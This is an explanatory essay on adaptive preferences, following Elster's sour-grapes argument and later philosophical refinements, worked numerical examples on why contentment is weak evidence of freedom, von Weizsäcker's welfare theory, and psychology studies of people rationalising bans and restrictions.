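# Adaptive preferences: when contentment hides a lack of options

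## Why a satisfied person may not be free

In a fable that goes back to Aesop, a hungry fox jumps for grapes high on a vine but cannot reach them. He walks off saying they are sour and he doesn't need them. Anyone who judged his situation by what he now says he wants would find nothing wrong with it.

In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) gave the standard name, adaptive preference, to what happens when the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. If people's wants follow their options, their satisfaction can stay high while their options shrink. This is a problem for a government that tracks life satisfaction and for a company that takes continued use of its product as a sign of approval.

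Utilitarianism holds that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare, which Elster took to mean the satisfaction of people's wants. In the title chapter of *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), he asks why satisfied wants should settle what is just when the available options may have shaped those wants. For the utilitarian, keeping the fox in the fable from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he was convinced he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping him from them. The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, adds that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Satisfying wants would then give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

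### The terms, with one example

Suppose Ana sings in a choir that meets across town on Tuesday evenings. She has no car, and the bus company stops running the evening bus.

Strictly speaking, a preference ranks alternatives, as when Ana would rather sing on a Tuesday than stay at home. Writers on adaptive preferences use the word more loosely. Jessica Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that it covers "evaluative states" in general, so Ana's wish to sing counts even if she doesn't compare it with anything.

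Ana's feasible set is the set of options she can actually obtain. While the bus ran, she could go to the choir, visit the library near her flat or spend the evening at home. Now only the library and the evening at home remain. Nobody has forbidden her to sing, so a list of what the law permits would be a poor guide to her feasible set.

A year later Ana calls herself a homebody and says she doesn't want to sing in a choir. If the missing bus caused this, she has an adaptive preference, which is a want formed or changed because of what the person can or cannot get. Some authors add that the change must be unconscious, or that the want must be bad for the person. The fable of the fox and the grapes fits the definition only roughly, as Holton points out. A fox who declares ripe grapes sour is mistaken about the grapes. In a clearer case, he would judge them correctly and stop wanting them, without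 making any error.

The missing bus has become a hidden constraint, a limit on someone's options that their stated wants and satisfaction do not reveal. It was not hidden in the first month, when Ana complained about it. But people can stop complaining for reasons other than adaptation. Begon observes that people in hardship may cope by claiming to prefer their situation as well as by coming to prefer it, and Ana may be pretending to be content.

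A preference-based measure of how well off someone is depends on how far their present wants are satisfied. If Ana still rates her evenings at eight out of ten, such a measure shows no loss. An option-based measure depends on what the person could choose or bring about. A count of the places Ana could reach by seven o'clock would show a loss. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what a person is really able to do or be, is option-based, as are some formal measures from AI research.

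Either kind of measure may need a baseline, an earlier or hypothetical situation to compare with the present one. Ana has lost something compared with last year's timetable, but nothing compared with a village that never had an evening bus. A researcher who starts counting her options after the bus has gone will miss the loss. Someone also has to decide which options to count, and adapted preferences can influence that choice. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, warns that a group brought up to expect little may leave out valuable things when researchers ask it to draw up the list.

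### A want's history and a want's harm

Some writers use "adaptive preference" for any want with a certain kind of history, while others reserve it for such wants that are also bad for the person who has them. Many later disputes depend on this difference, though often neither side mentions it.

For Elster, a preference is adaptive because of how it formed. The preference changes unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Robeyns stresses that Elster's notion refers only to this process and contains no standard of what is good for anyone. Ana can therefore have an adaptive preference whether or not the choir did her good.

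Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes on development and women's deprivation, argued in 2011 that this leaves out many of the cases people care about. Her definition, which Robeyns quotes, has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing; it formed under conditions that do not favour such flourishing; and we do not think the person would have formed it under conditions that do. Two of these parts concern the preference's history, as Elster's account does, but Khader adds a test of harm and does not require the process to be unconscious. Ana's new taste for staying in does not meet her test of harm, since people can flourish without a choir.

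Begon describes two harder cases. In the first, a woman chooses genital cutting after careful thought because it is a means to marriage, her only route to economic security. She is not fooling herself, so Elster's sense does not apply, yet we may well refuse to take her choice as evidence that the arrangement is acceptable. In the second, a woman has never thought about the procedure and simply does not want it. Her preference is unreflective, but nobody considers it suspect. A test for injustice based only on how carefully a person formed her preferences would therefore flag the second woman rather than the first.

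The two senses also lead to different conclusions about whether a person is autonomous, meaning that they govern their own choices. Some feminist philosophers treat adaptive preferences as clear examples of lost autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, while Khader regards them as compatible with it. They disagree partly about what autonomy requires and partly because they define adaptive preferences differently. A preference formed without the person's awareness is hard to call self-governed, but a harmful choice among bad options may be as well reasoned as any other. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader gives a practical reason for leaving autonomy out of the definition: she thinks including it makes others especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

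Begon responds by distinguishing two kinds of adaptive preferences. "Well-being adaptive preferences" are a poor guide to what is good for the person, and "justice adaptive preferences" are a poor guide to what others owe her. A woman may be the best judge of how her life is going but a bad judge of what she is owed, or the other way round. Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptation a red herring, arguing that something else explains what is wrong in the troubling cases. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), an article in the journal *Utilitas* that discusses his argument, finds no consensus among philosophers about what makes these preferences problematic.

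Dorsey has a point. Everyone's wants respond to circumstances, and it is hard to see why that alone should make a want bad. But his argument does not refute the narrower claim that contentment can be poor evidence of a person's options. If Ana would report the same contentment with or without the bus, no one can infer from her contentment whether the bus is running.

### From "satisfied" to "free"

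Satisfaction can be stronger or weaker evidence that a person is free, and an example with invented numbers shows how to measure its strength. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are constrained and the other 500 are free, meaning only that the constraint in question does not affect them. If 80% of the free people and 30% of the constrained people are satisfied, then 400 free people and 150 constrained people are satisfied. A person picked at random has a 50% chance of being free. Learning that this person is satisfied raises the probability to 400/550, or about 73%.

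If the constrained people adapt, so that 75% of them are satisfied instead of 30%, the satisfied group grows to 775. It still includes the same 400 free people, so the probability that a satisfied person is free falls to 400/775, or 52%, even though nobody's options have changed.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied people who are free | 400 | 400 |
| Satisfied people who are constrained | 150 | 375 |
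| Share of all 1,000 who are satisfied | 55% | 77.5% |
| Probability that a satisfied person is free | 73% | 52% |
| Probability that a dissatisfied person is constrained | 78% | 56% |

How strongly satisfaction indicates freedom depends on the ratio between the satisfaction rates of free and constrained people. If 80% of free people and 30% of constrained people say they are satisfied, a satisfied answer multiplies the odds that the person is free by about 2.7. If the rate among constrained people is 75%, the answer multiplies the odds by less than 1.1. That raises the probability that the person is free from 50% to only about 52%, so the answer is almost no evidence of freedom. If the constrained group's rate were also 80%, the answer would carry no information, and if it were higher, satisfaction would become weak evidence of constraint.

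In the table, overall satisfaction rose by more than twenty points while everyone's feasible set stayed the same. An official who watched only the average would report an improvement, and would be right if satisfaction is good in itself, but nobody became freer. Complaints also lost most of their value as evidence of constraint. Before adaptation, a dissatisfied person was very probably constrained, but afterwards few people were dissatisfied, and nearly half of them were free people who were unhappy about something else.

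Fear of complaining or a wish to please the interviewer would damage the measurement just as much if it raised the 30% to 75%. But the cause matters a good deal to someone who wants to repair the measurement, because a person who is hiding a want still has it, and a more private interview might reveal it.

Begon separates three ways of finding out about preferences: watching what people choose, asking how satisfied they are, and asking what they would prefer if things were otherwise. Ana's choice of the library shows only that she prefers it to her other remaining options, and her satisfaction rating of eight out of ten shows that she does not mind much. But asked whether she would go back to the choir if the bus returned, she might say yes without hesitation. Begon allows that such answers can be reliable when choices and expressed satisfaction are not. They will sometimes be unreliable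 too, because someone whose wants have adapted thoroughly may sincerely say no.

### From "does not want it" to "was kept from it"

Adaptation can make Ana's lack of interest useless as evidence that she is free, but that does not make it evidence that she is deprived. In the population above, a satisfied person was still slightly more likely to be free than constrained, even after adaptation.

Suppose that 900 residents of Ana's town can reach the choir and 100 cannot, because there is no bus. Among those who can reach it, 90% have no wish to sing. Among those who cannot, adaptation has raised the figure to 98%. So 908 people do not want to join, and 98 of them cannot reach the choir. But if those 98 originally had tastes like their neighbours', 90 of them would not have wanted to join anyway. The lack of a bus therefore explains the indifference of about eight people in 908. A campaigner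 who assumed that each indifferent resident had lost interest because they could not reach the choir would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

The result is very different for something that almost everyone with access wants, such as enough to eat. If, among the same 900 people with access and 100 without, only 2% of those with access do not want it, compared with 40% of those without, then 58 people do not want it, and 40 of them lack it. The lack explains the indifference of about 38 people, or roughly two in three of the 58. This share depends heavily on how unusual it is for people who have the option not to want it. That may be one reason why Khader's definition refers to basic flourishing. She also recommends the working assumption that people generally desire their own flourishing.

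Begon argues that officials who take every report of contentment at face value may fail to recognise oppression as mistreatment, because no one complains. But dismissing such reports silences people who already have too little say.

The evidence that deprivation shapes what people want is better for groups than for individuals. Tania Burchardt analysed the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. Robeyns reports her finding that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. This pattern is hard to explain as a coincidence of individual tastes, but it does not show which of the teenagers who left school would have stayed if they had grown up in better circumstances. Robeyns concedes that researchers cannot always remove such effects from their data. In a 2009 review for development studies,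 David Clark found only limited support for the adaptation argument in the available evidence, which he thought was hard to interpret.

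## The fox and the grapes: Elster's account of wants shaped by limits

Votes and cost-benefit analyses both combine what people want into a decision for the group. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) lists the assumptions behind the formal theory of such procedures. One is that people's wants do not depend on which alternatives they face. Adaptive preferences violate this assumption, which Elster thought was a serious problem for utilitarianism.

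Elster first made the argument in a 1982 essay, also called *Sour grapes*, and aimed it at every variety of utilitarianism. It applies whether utilitarians judge single acts or general rules, and whether they add up welfare or average it, because every version starts from people's wants. If an official refuses the fox the grapes because the fox does not want them, the official is relying on a preference that the fox has only because it expected to be refused.

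This removes one justification for refusing the fox the grapes, but it does not show that he should have them, since somebody else may be hungrier. Elster also does not want officials to correct people's wants. In the 1986 essay he considers the objection that any cure for adaptive preferences would amount to censorship, and he looks for an alternative in public debate, where people may come to want different things after hearing reasons. But he adds that people who praise the common good in public might end up caring about it merely to bring their wants into line with their words, and a want formed that way would be hardly more autonomous than the fox's.

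### The Industrial Revolution

In Elster's main historical example, people become less satisfied while their situation arguably improves. Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) reconstructs the example with three societies: the pre-industrial one, the industrial one that replaced it, and a fairer industrial one that never came about. The ratings below are invented to fit the pattern.

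| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society as it was | Fairer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings before industrialisation | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| People's ratings afterwards | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the first society, rate it at 8 and want nothing else more. Afterwards they live in the second, industrial society and rate it at 5. A utilitarian who compares satisfaction at the two dates concludes that industrialisation was a loss. Yet people who have been through it now rate the old life at only 3 and would not go back. They give industrial life a low rating because they compare it with the fairer society, which they want and cannot have.

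Elster suggests that these people have become more autonomous. If a person wants something better than the best option they can get, he argues, we may presume that their wants are autonomous, because wants that had shrunk to fit the available options would not extend beyond them. On this view, the frustration of industrial workers is partly a good sign, although it counts only as a loss when we measure satisfaction.

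If a person wants something outside their feasible set, we can presume that their limits have not shaped their wants, but this is not proof, because people sometimes want a thing because they cannot have it. Nor does contentment prove that limits have shaped a person's wants, since their favourite option may happen to be available.

Mongin also points out that the example passes one of Elster's tests of autonomy but fails another, which Elster proposes tentatively. Under that test, a change in the feasible set should never reverse a strict preference, but the people in the table prefer the old life before industrialization and industrial life after it. Mongin further asks how villagers could have rated an industrial society before anyone had seen one. The utilitarian comparison needs only the 8 and the 5, which both come from people rating the life they lead.

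These two objections partly cancel out. If the villagers had no opinion about factories, the ratings of 6 and 7 should be dropped, which leaves no earlier preference for industrialisation to reverse. The later ratings are easier to defend, because a mill worker who has never lived in a fairer society can still say that she wants shorter hours and better pay. The example still contrasts people who wanted nothing beyond their reach with people who did. It depends heavily on whether the villagers really wanted nothing more, such as lower rents, which is a question for historians.

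### Other ways for a want to change

Elster takes care to separate adaptation from processes that resemble it. Ana, the singer who lost her evening bus, can illustrate them.

| Process | What changes | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference formation | The want, through an unconscious drive | Over a year she stops wanting to sing, without ever deciding to |
| Character planning | The want, by her own design | She resolves to stop pining for the choir and cultivates a taste for reading |
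| Learning | The want, through experience or information | She sings with a friend's choir for a month and finds that rehearsals bore her |
| Precommitment | The feasible set, by her own design | Before her exams she asks the conductor to give her place away, so that she can't be tempted |
| Manipulation | The want, by someone else's design | The bus company pays for advertisements that make evenings out seem vulgar |
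| Rationalisation | A belief, while the want stays the same | She persuades herself that the choir has become very bad |
| Counter-adaptive preference formation | The want, which grows because the option has gone | She was lukewarm about singing until the bus stopped, and now longs for it |

The model for character planning is the Stoic or the Buddhist, who trains himself to want only what he can have. In his preface to *Sour grapes*, Elster says that his earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, was too enthusiastic about people's ability to choose their own character. People can't reach some states by aiming at them directly. For example, a person who tries hard to be spontaneous will fail. Ana can join a reading group and hope to enjoy it, but she can't stop missing the choir just by deciding to.

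The standard example of precommitment is Ulysses, who asked his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. He changed his options to suit his wants, which is the reverse of what happened to the fox. Precommitment and adaptation can also occur together, as in Mongin's case of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier deliberately gives up the option of staying safe, and the danger may then harden him without his noticing. If he foresaw this and hoped for it, he was using adaptation for character planning.

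Contented workers benefit their employer, but this does not show that the employer manipulated them into being content. On Elster's general view of explanation, as Mongin describes it, the benefits of a social pattern explain why it exists only if someone can point to the mechanism by which those benefits sustain it. The workers may have adapted on their own, in which case exposing the employer's propaganda would change nothing.

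Rationalisation is the hardest of these to distinguish from adaptation by behaviour alone. Suppose the fox thinks there is an 80% chance that the grapes are sweet, and he values sweet grapes at 10 and sour ones at minus 5. His expected value from eating them is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If he rationalises, he lowers the chance of sweetness to 20%, and the expected value falls to minus 2. If he instead keeps the belief but loses his taste for grapes, so that sweet ones are worth 0 to him, the expected value falls to minus 1. He walks away in both cases. If he then learns that the grapes are sweet, the value rises to 10 if he rationalised but only to 0 if he lost his taste for them, because accurate information corrects the rationalised belief but doesn't change the adapted want.

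Counter-adaptive preferences raise a different problem for anyone trying to satisfy people's wants. Elster calls them baffling, because granting such a want would remove the condition that produced it. His example in the book is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that this man can travel to either city at any time, so his feasible set never changes. The man's wants depend on where he is rather than on what he can reach, as the fox's do. A better example would be someone who starts longing for Paris when the border closes.

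### How to recognise adaptation

For Elster, the central mark of adaptation is that it happens without the person's awareness, or "behind his back", a phrase Holton quotes in his preface to *Sour grapes*. The fox does not decide to stop wanting grapes, and he could not give his inability to reach them as his reason. The discomfort that adaptation relieves is a form of what psychologists call cognitive dissonance, as LibreTexts notes. Although this mark is the clearest in theory, it is the least useful in practice because the person cannot report the process and an observer cannot see it.

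Elster therefore adds two signs that an observer might be able to see. Adaptation typically makes people think less of the options they cannot have, while character planning tends to make them think more of the ones they can. Ana would come to think poorly of choirs if she were adapting, but well of the library if she were planning. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, changing a want more than the constraint requires, which someone adjusting her wants on purpose has no reason to do. After losing one choir, Ana might lose interest in music altogether and ignore lunchtime concerts she could easily walk to.

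Downgrading an option that someone has lost is hard to distinguish from upgrading the ones she still has. Suppose that Ana rates the choir at 8, the library at 5 and an evening at home at 3, and then can no longer attend the choir. If she downgrades the choir by 4, her ratings become 4, 5 and 3. If she instead upgrades the other two options by 4, they become 8, 9 and 7. The gaps between the options are the same in both cases, and so are her choices. Mongin explains that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so adding 4 to every rating changes nothing. An interviewer could tell the two cases apart only by assuming that Ana's ratings have a fixed zero, such as the point at which she would rather have no evening at all.

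Overshooting is more promising because it makes a prediction about options that remain open. If Ana avoids the lunchtime concerts too, the missing bus alone does not explain it. But Mongin points out that nobody had tested the prediction when he wrote, and that mixed cases would complicate any test. If the soldier at the front becomes recklessly indifferent to danger, we learn little, because he both planned his change and underwent it. Ana could also have tired of music for some unrelated reason.

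### Reopening the option

Lifting a constraint is another way to find out whether it shaped a want. If the company restores the evening bus and Ana goes back to the choir with her old enthusiasm, her indifference probably depended on the bus being gone. If she stays at home, perhaps her tastes had changed for good reasons. Elster sorts changes in preference partly by whether they are reversible, and he treats habit and learning as important cases of irreversible change.

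Habit and learning look alike from the outside. Mongin describes a farmer who once worked in the city and has returned to farming. He may prefer the country because he has tried both lives and knows which suits him, or because he grew up there and is, as Mongin puts it, an addict. Offering him another job in the city would not show which explanation is right, since he would refuse it in either case.

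The test misses adaptations that have become habits. Suppose Ana slowly lost her wish to sing because there was no bus, and after ten years of quiet evenings she found staying in comfortable. When the bus returns, she still stays home. Her preference for staying in began as an adaptation, but it no longer depends on the constraint. The longer an option has been closed, the less a failure to return to it proves, and the cases that worry people most, such as lifelong poverty, are the ones in which the option has been closed longest.

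Learning can complicate the test. Without the bus, Ana might have discovered that she likes reading more than she ever liked singing. If she then stays at home when the bus returns, the test rightly suggests an informed change of taste, though she would never have made the discovery if the bus had kept running. Or she might have lost interest in singing before the bus stopped, gone back out of curiosity when it returned, and found that a new conductor had transformed the choir. Her want would then appear to have returned, although the lack of a bus never suppressed it. Someone who never had the option poses a further problem, because she has no earlier want to recover and may need to try the thing before she has a view on it.

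A returning want is thus better evidence than a missing one. The evidence is stronger if the person takes up the old option quickly, before learning anything new, and if people who never lost the option show no similar rise in interest. Even then, it does not show that the want had gone, since Ana may have wanted to sing all year and kept quiet about it.

### What adaptation does to autonomy

Reopening the option helps to establish what caused a want, but not why a want with that cause should count for less. Elster argues that adaptation undermines autonomy, though he admits in *The Market and the Forum* that he cannot give a positive account of autonomous preferences. He compares autonomy in desires to good judgment in beliefs, then lists processes that detract from autonomy, such as adapting to what is possible, conforming to what others do and clinging to what one has always done. He also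 includes their opposites, such as craving novelty or wanting to differ from everyone else.

Ben Colburn, a philosopher who agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, objects that Elster defines autonomous wants only by exclusion. A want counts as autonomous if no process on Elster's list produced it, but Elster doesn't explain why those processes belong on the list and others do not. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether a new case, such as a taste acquired from a persuasive teacher, should count as autonomous.

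Colburn also complains that Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning in several ways that conflict. A Stoic who teaches himself to despise wealth is planning his character, because he does it on purpose, but he also downgrades what he lacks, as adapters typically do. A prisoner who unconsciously comes to love his daily walk resembles an adapter, but he has upgraded something he can have, which is more typical of character planning. If these differences are only rough symptoms, such exceptions are not a problem, but then something else has to decide the hard cases.

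On Colburn's account, a preference is covertly influenced if its explanation must stay hidden from the person for the process to work. The fox seems to be a clear case, because thinking "I have stopped wanting these grapes only because I can't reach them" would spoil the effect. A Stoic, by contrast, can know exactly why he has stopped caring about money and still not care. Colburn thinks covert influence threatens autonomy because a person can hardly have decided for herself on a preference whose real explanation has to stay hidden from her.

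The word "necessarily" is essential. Ana may not know that she loves music because her grandmother sang to her, but learning this would not disturb her love of music, so the influence was not covert in Colburn's sense. The word also makes the criterion difficult to apply. Suppose Ana works out that her indifference to the choir came from the missing bus, and she remains indifferent. Either the process never needed to be hidden, in which case a preference that looks adaptive does not count as adaptive under Colburn's criterion, or it needed to be hidden at the start and she is now indifferent out of habit. We would need a detailed history of her wants to know which. Under the same criterion, the woman in Begon's example who chooses genital cutting after careful thought does not have an adaptive preference either, which is the right result if the question is her autonomy.

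The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by examining a person's reasons. Suppose an applicant wants a research post for its laboratory and salary, fails to get it, and announces that he prefers a teaching post he has already been offered. If he still cares as much about laboratories and salaries, and the teaching post has neither, his overall preference no longer fits his reasons. Bovens identifies this mismatch as the fault in sour grapes. In successful character planning, the applicant's reasons also change, so that he prefers teaching because he has come to care more about students. An interviewer can look for a mismatch by asking about the features of each job separately. However, a thorough adaptation would change the applicant's reasons along with his preference, and would then pass as character planning.

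Donald Bruckner goes further in defending adapted wants, arguing that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing. He presumes that a person's wants ordinarily give her some reason to act, though other considerations can outweigh it. The fact that a want arose from limited options does not by itself cancel that reason. The test for Bruckner is the person's own appraisal of the want. If a violinist injures her hand, becomes a teacher and, after thinking it over, stands by her new devotion to teaching, it would be odd to tell her that she has no real reason to teach.

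Bruckner's opponents can reply that a person who aims very low to avoid disappointment may waste her talents, even if she sincerely approves of her choice. Bruckner rejects that view but concedes that the notion of reflective approval needs more work. People can approve on reflection of wants that are plainly irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the test instead required full information about every alternative, hardly anyone could pass it.

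Bruckner's argument seems right about the violinist's reasons, but a utilitarian official cannot use it to defend the status quo. Her approval gives her a reason to carry on teaching, but we can't learn from it whether she lost her hand to bad luck or to an employer who ignored safety rules, or whether surgery could restore it. Even when someone has excellent reasons to make the best of bad options, other people can have excellent reasons to improve them.

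### Can satisfied wants still guide policy?

In his preface to *Sour grapes*, Holton makes two complaints about want satisfaction. One is that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. The other doesn't depend on unlimited adaptation. Holton thinks that even if the fox is now content, the fox would have done better with the grapes, so satisfying his adapted preference is not good enough.

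The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker partly answers the complaint about limitless adaptation in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He compares shifting preferences to a measuring rod that changes length with the table it measures. Such a rod is useless if it changes unpredictably, but it may still measure tables if we know how it changes. He proposes that preferences change according to a kind of conservatism. People resist leaving what they are used to, and once a change has happened, they get used to the new position and resist leaving that.

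Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "adaptive" when they respond to what people actually consume, whereas Elster uses the word for preferences that respond to what people are able to get. If Ana had always stayed in on Tuesdays even though the bus ran past her door, her attachment to staying in could be adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense but would not be in Elster's. Von Weizsäcker's definition also doesn't require the process to be unconscious.

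His main result concerns improvement sequences, which are series of changes in which each step is an improvement by the preferences the person has at the time, even though those preferences shift. If such a series could run in a circle, a person could approve every step and end up where they began, which would make "improvement" meaningless. Von Weizsäcker proves that this cannot happen if preferences are adaptive in his sense and meet conditions he calls continuity, non-satiation and regularity. He also proves a converse. If no improvement sequence is circular, and if what people eventually choose on a given budget does not depend on their initial preferences, then their preferences are adaptive and a fixed scale exists. One bundle of goods ranks higher on that scale than another when a person can reach it from the other by a series of improvements. In a later article, *Adaptive Preferences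 and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) concludes that welfare economics has circle-free improvements to work with if and only if preferences are adaptive.

An example much simpler than his model shows why conservatism prevents circles. Suppose a man would score London at 10 and Paris at 12 if he were used to neither, and that he adds a bonus to whichever city he lives in.

| Adjustment for the city he lives in | When he lives in London | When he lives in Paris | Result |
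|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | London 11, Paris 12 | London 10, Paris 13 | He moves to Paris and stays |
| Bonus of 3 | London 13, Paris 12 | London 10, Paris 15 | He stays wherever he is |
| Penalty of 3 | London 7, Paris 12 | London 10, Paris 9 | He moves back and forth for ever |

If the city he lives in gets a bonus of any size, he moves only to a city with a higher underlying score, so he can never return to one he has left. If it gets a penalty instead, he is like Elster's traveller between London and Paris, and he sees each move as an improvement even though his moves take him in a circle.

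This answers the worry that shifting wants make all talk of improvement meaningless. It does not apply to limitless adaptation, in which people want nothing beyond what they have, because von Weizsäcker's condition of non-satiation, roughly that people would always like more of something, excludes that case. It is also an open question whether real preferences are conservative in the way he requires. In the 2013 draft he offers the claim that they are as a hypothesis he expects psychologists to confirm.

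Holton's other complaint is harder to answer. With a bonus of 3, the man in London is content, and he would turn down a move to the city with the higher underlying score. Von Weizsäcker recognises that in such cases, where people end up depends on where they started, and they may settle on something that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. He hopes that innovators will help, because entrepreneurs launch products that most people would have rejected in advance, and people who get used to them agree that the change was an improvement.

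But their agreement is weak evidence. If we move the man with a bonus of 3 from London to Paris against his will, he prefers London by 13 to 12 before the move and Paris by 15 to 10 after it. If we move him from Paris to London, he prefers Paris by 15 to 10 before the move and London by 13 to 12 after it. He opposes each move beforehand and is glad of it later, even though Paris is the better city.

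## A ban on bottled water: when people come to accept a restriction

The man who opposes every move and is glad of it afterwards is a hypothetical example. Psychologists were able to look for the same change of mind in real people in 2014, when San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on city property. The restriction was mild, since residents could still buy bottled water in shops.

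The psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed residents through Facebook. Twenty-nine people answered the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group thought the ban less inconvenient and less threatening to people's rights and freedoms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin concludes that people rationalise an unwelcome reality more once it arrives than while they only expect it. Psychologists use "rationalise" more broadly than Elster does, to cover anything that makes a situation look better, including losing the desire itself.

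The bottle survey is weak evidence on its own. Different people answered before and after the ban, and with groups this small, the averages have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) before a conventional test can distinguish the difference from chance. Residents may also have discovered that the ban hardly affected them, which would be learning rather than adaptation. And Laurin asked about the ban, so we don't know whether anyone wanted bottled water less, since people can come to think a rule reasonable and still want what it forbids.

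Laurin's next study followed smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. The smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places, then answered the same question again later. 127 of them answered again two days before the law took effect, and their estimates didn't change. The other 121 answered again two days after it took effect, and claimed to have smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. In Elster's terms this is a changed belief, and the smokers may have wanted to smoke on the patio as much as ever. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become an offence.

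In the best of the field studies, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and within three days after his inauguration. The same people answered each time, and this was the only one of the three studies for which she registered her analysis plan in advance. Among people whose opinion had changed after the inauguration, about two-thirds had become more favourable to him and a third less. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift also appeared among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony and among people who said they had learned nothing new about him. That counts against learning as the explanation, although people are not always good judges of what has influenced them. But a new president doesn't remove an option in the way a ban does, and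 we can't tell from any of these surveys whether the change lasted beyond a few days.

### Why it matters whether a ban is final

A restriction can also make people want something more, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 experiment, participants thought much more highly of a record after learning they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, point out that anyone who wanted the record badly enough could have bought it elsewhere. In most research on rationalisation, by contrast, the unwelcome event had already happened or was certain to happen.

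They therefore proposed that people accept restrictions that are absolute (complete, certain and permanent) and react against the rest. Laurin, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, reasons that wanting something more strongly is useful if it motivates someone to fight a restriction they might beat, but that if they can't beat it, they are better off giving up.

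To test this, the researchers had 76 students read that experts believed lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students read only this. The rest also read that the government had decided to lower the limits, and either that the law would definitely take effect or that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who were told the law was certain favoured lower limits more than those who read only the expert opinion. Students who were told it was probable favoured them less than those who read only the expert opinion, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both differences appeared only among students who drove often.

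Laurin and colleagues tested whether people accept a law that is certain to pass simply because the apparent lack of opposition makes it look like a better law. Of 258 US residents, half read about an American ban on using phones while driving and half about an Indian one. If readers were only inferring the ban's merits from its chances of passing, the country should have made no difference. But when the ban was certain to pass, people who read about the American ban placed less importance on using a phone at the wheel than people who read about the Indian one. When the ban was only likely to pass, they placed more importance on it than the other group did. Whether the ban had a very small or a reasonable chance of failing made no detectable difference.

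Of these studies, the phone experiment comes closest to the fable, because people rated the thing they were about to lose as well as how much they would mind losing it. But they gave their ratings straight after reading about the ban, before they had lost anything. The experiments also varied only how certain the restriction was, so it is an extrapolation to say that people will accept a complete or permanent restriction more readily than a partial or temporary one. The researchers doubt that certainty is always enough, and suggest that Americans would not come to accept a sudden law under which the state arranged all marriages.

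### Fees, elections and art posters

An earlier study, *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002), found acceptance where this theory seems to predict reactance. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, the researchers gave 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University one of five forecasts, supposedly made by experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

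Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose, and rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win. Democrats likewise rated Gore lower as his chances fell, and there was weaker evidence that they rated Bush higher as his chances rose. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern. This suggests that the partisans weren't just following the crowd, since that should have shifted the ratings of uncommitted people at least as much.

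In a further experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small increase or cut in their tuition fees. They rated a large cut as less desirable when it was unlikely, much as the fox dismisses the grapes he can't reach. They also rated a large increase as less undesirable when it was likely. Small changes produced neither effect. The students still preferred cuts to increases whatever the odds.

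An 80% chance of higher fees leaves a 20% chance of avoiding them, and on the account that Laurin and colleagues later gave, that chance should have provoked reactance. It may not have done so because the university's trustees set the fees and students could do little about it, whereas people can lobby officials before a vote. If so, reactance depends on whether resistance looks worthwhile, and probability is only a rough guide to that. Alternatively, people may react against a ban because it takes away a particular freedom, which a fee increase does not. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

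People also seem to grow fonder of something they have chosen when they cannot exchange it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to develop photographs, then had each of them give up one of two prints. Some students had a few days to change their minds, while others had to make a final choice. Only one student asked to swap, yet students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could have exchanged it. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to their feelings.

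These students knew before they chose whether the choice was final, so those who could not change it may just have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a study with art posters. Participants ranked nine posters, picked either their third or their fourth choice to take home, and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, people who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could had hardly moved theirs. The key comparisons involved only 25 students for the photographs and 29 for the posters, and both results were only just statistically significant.

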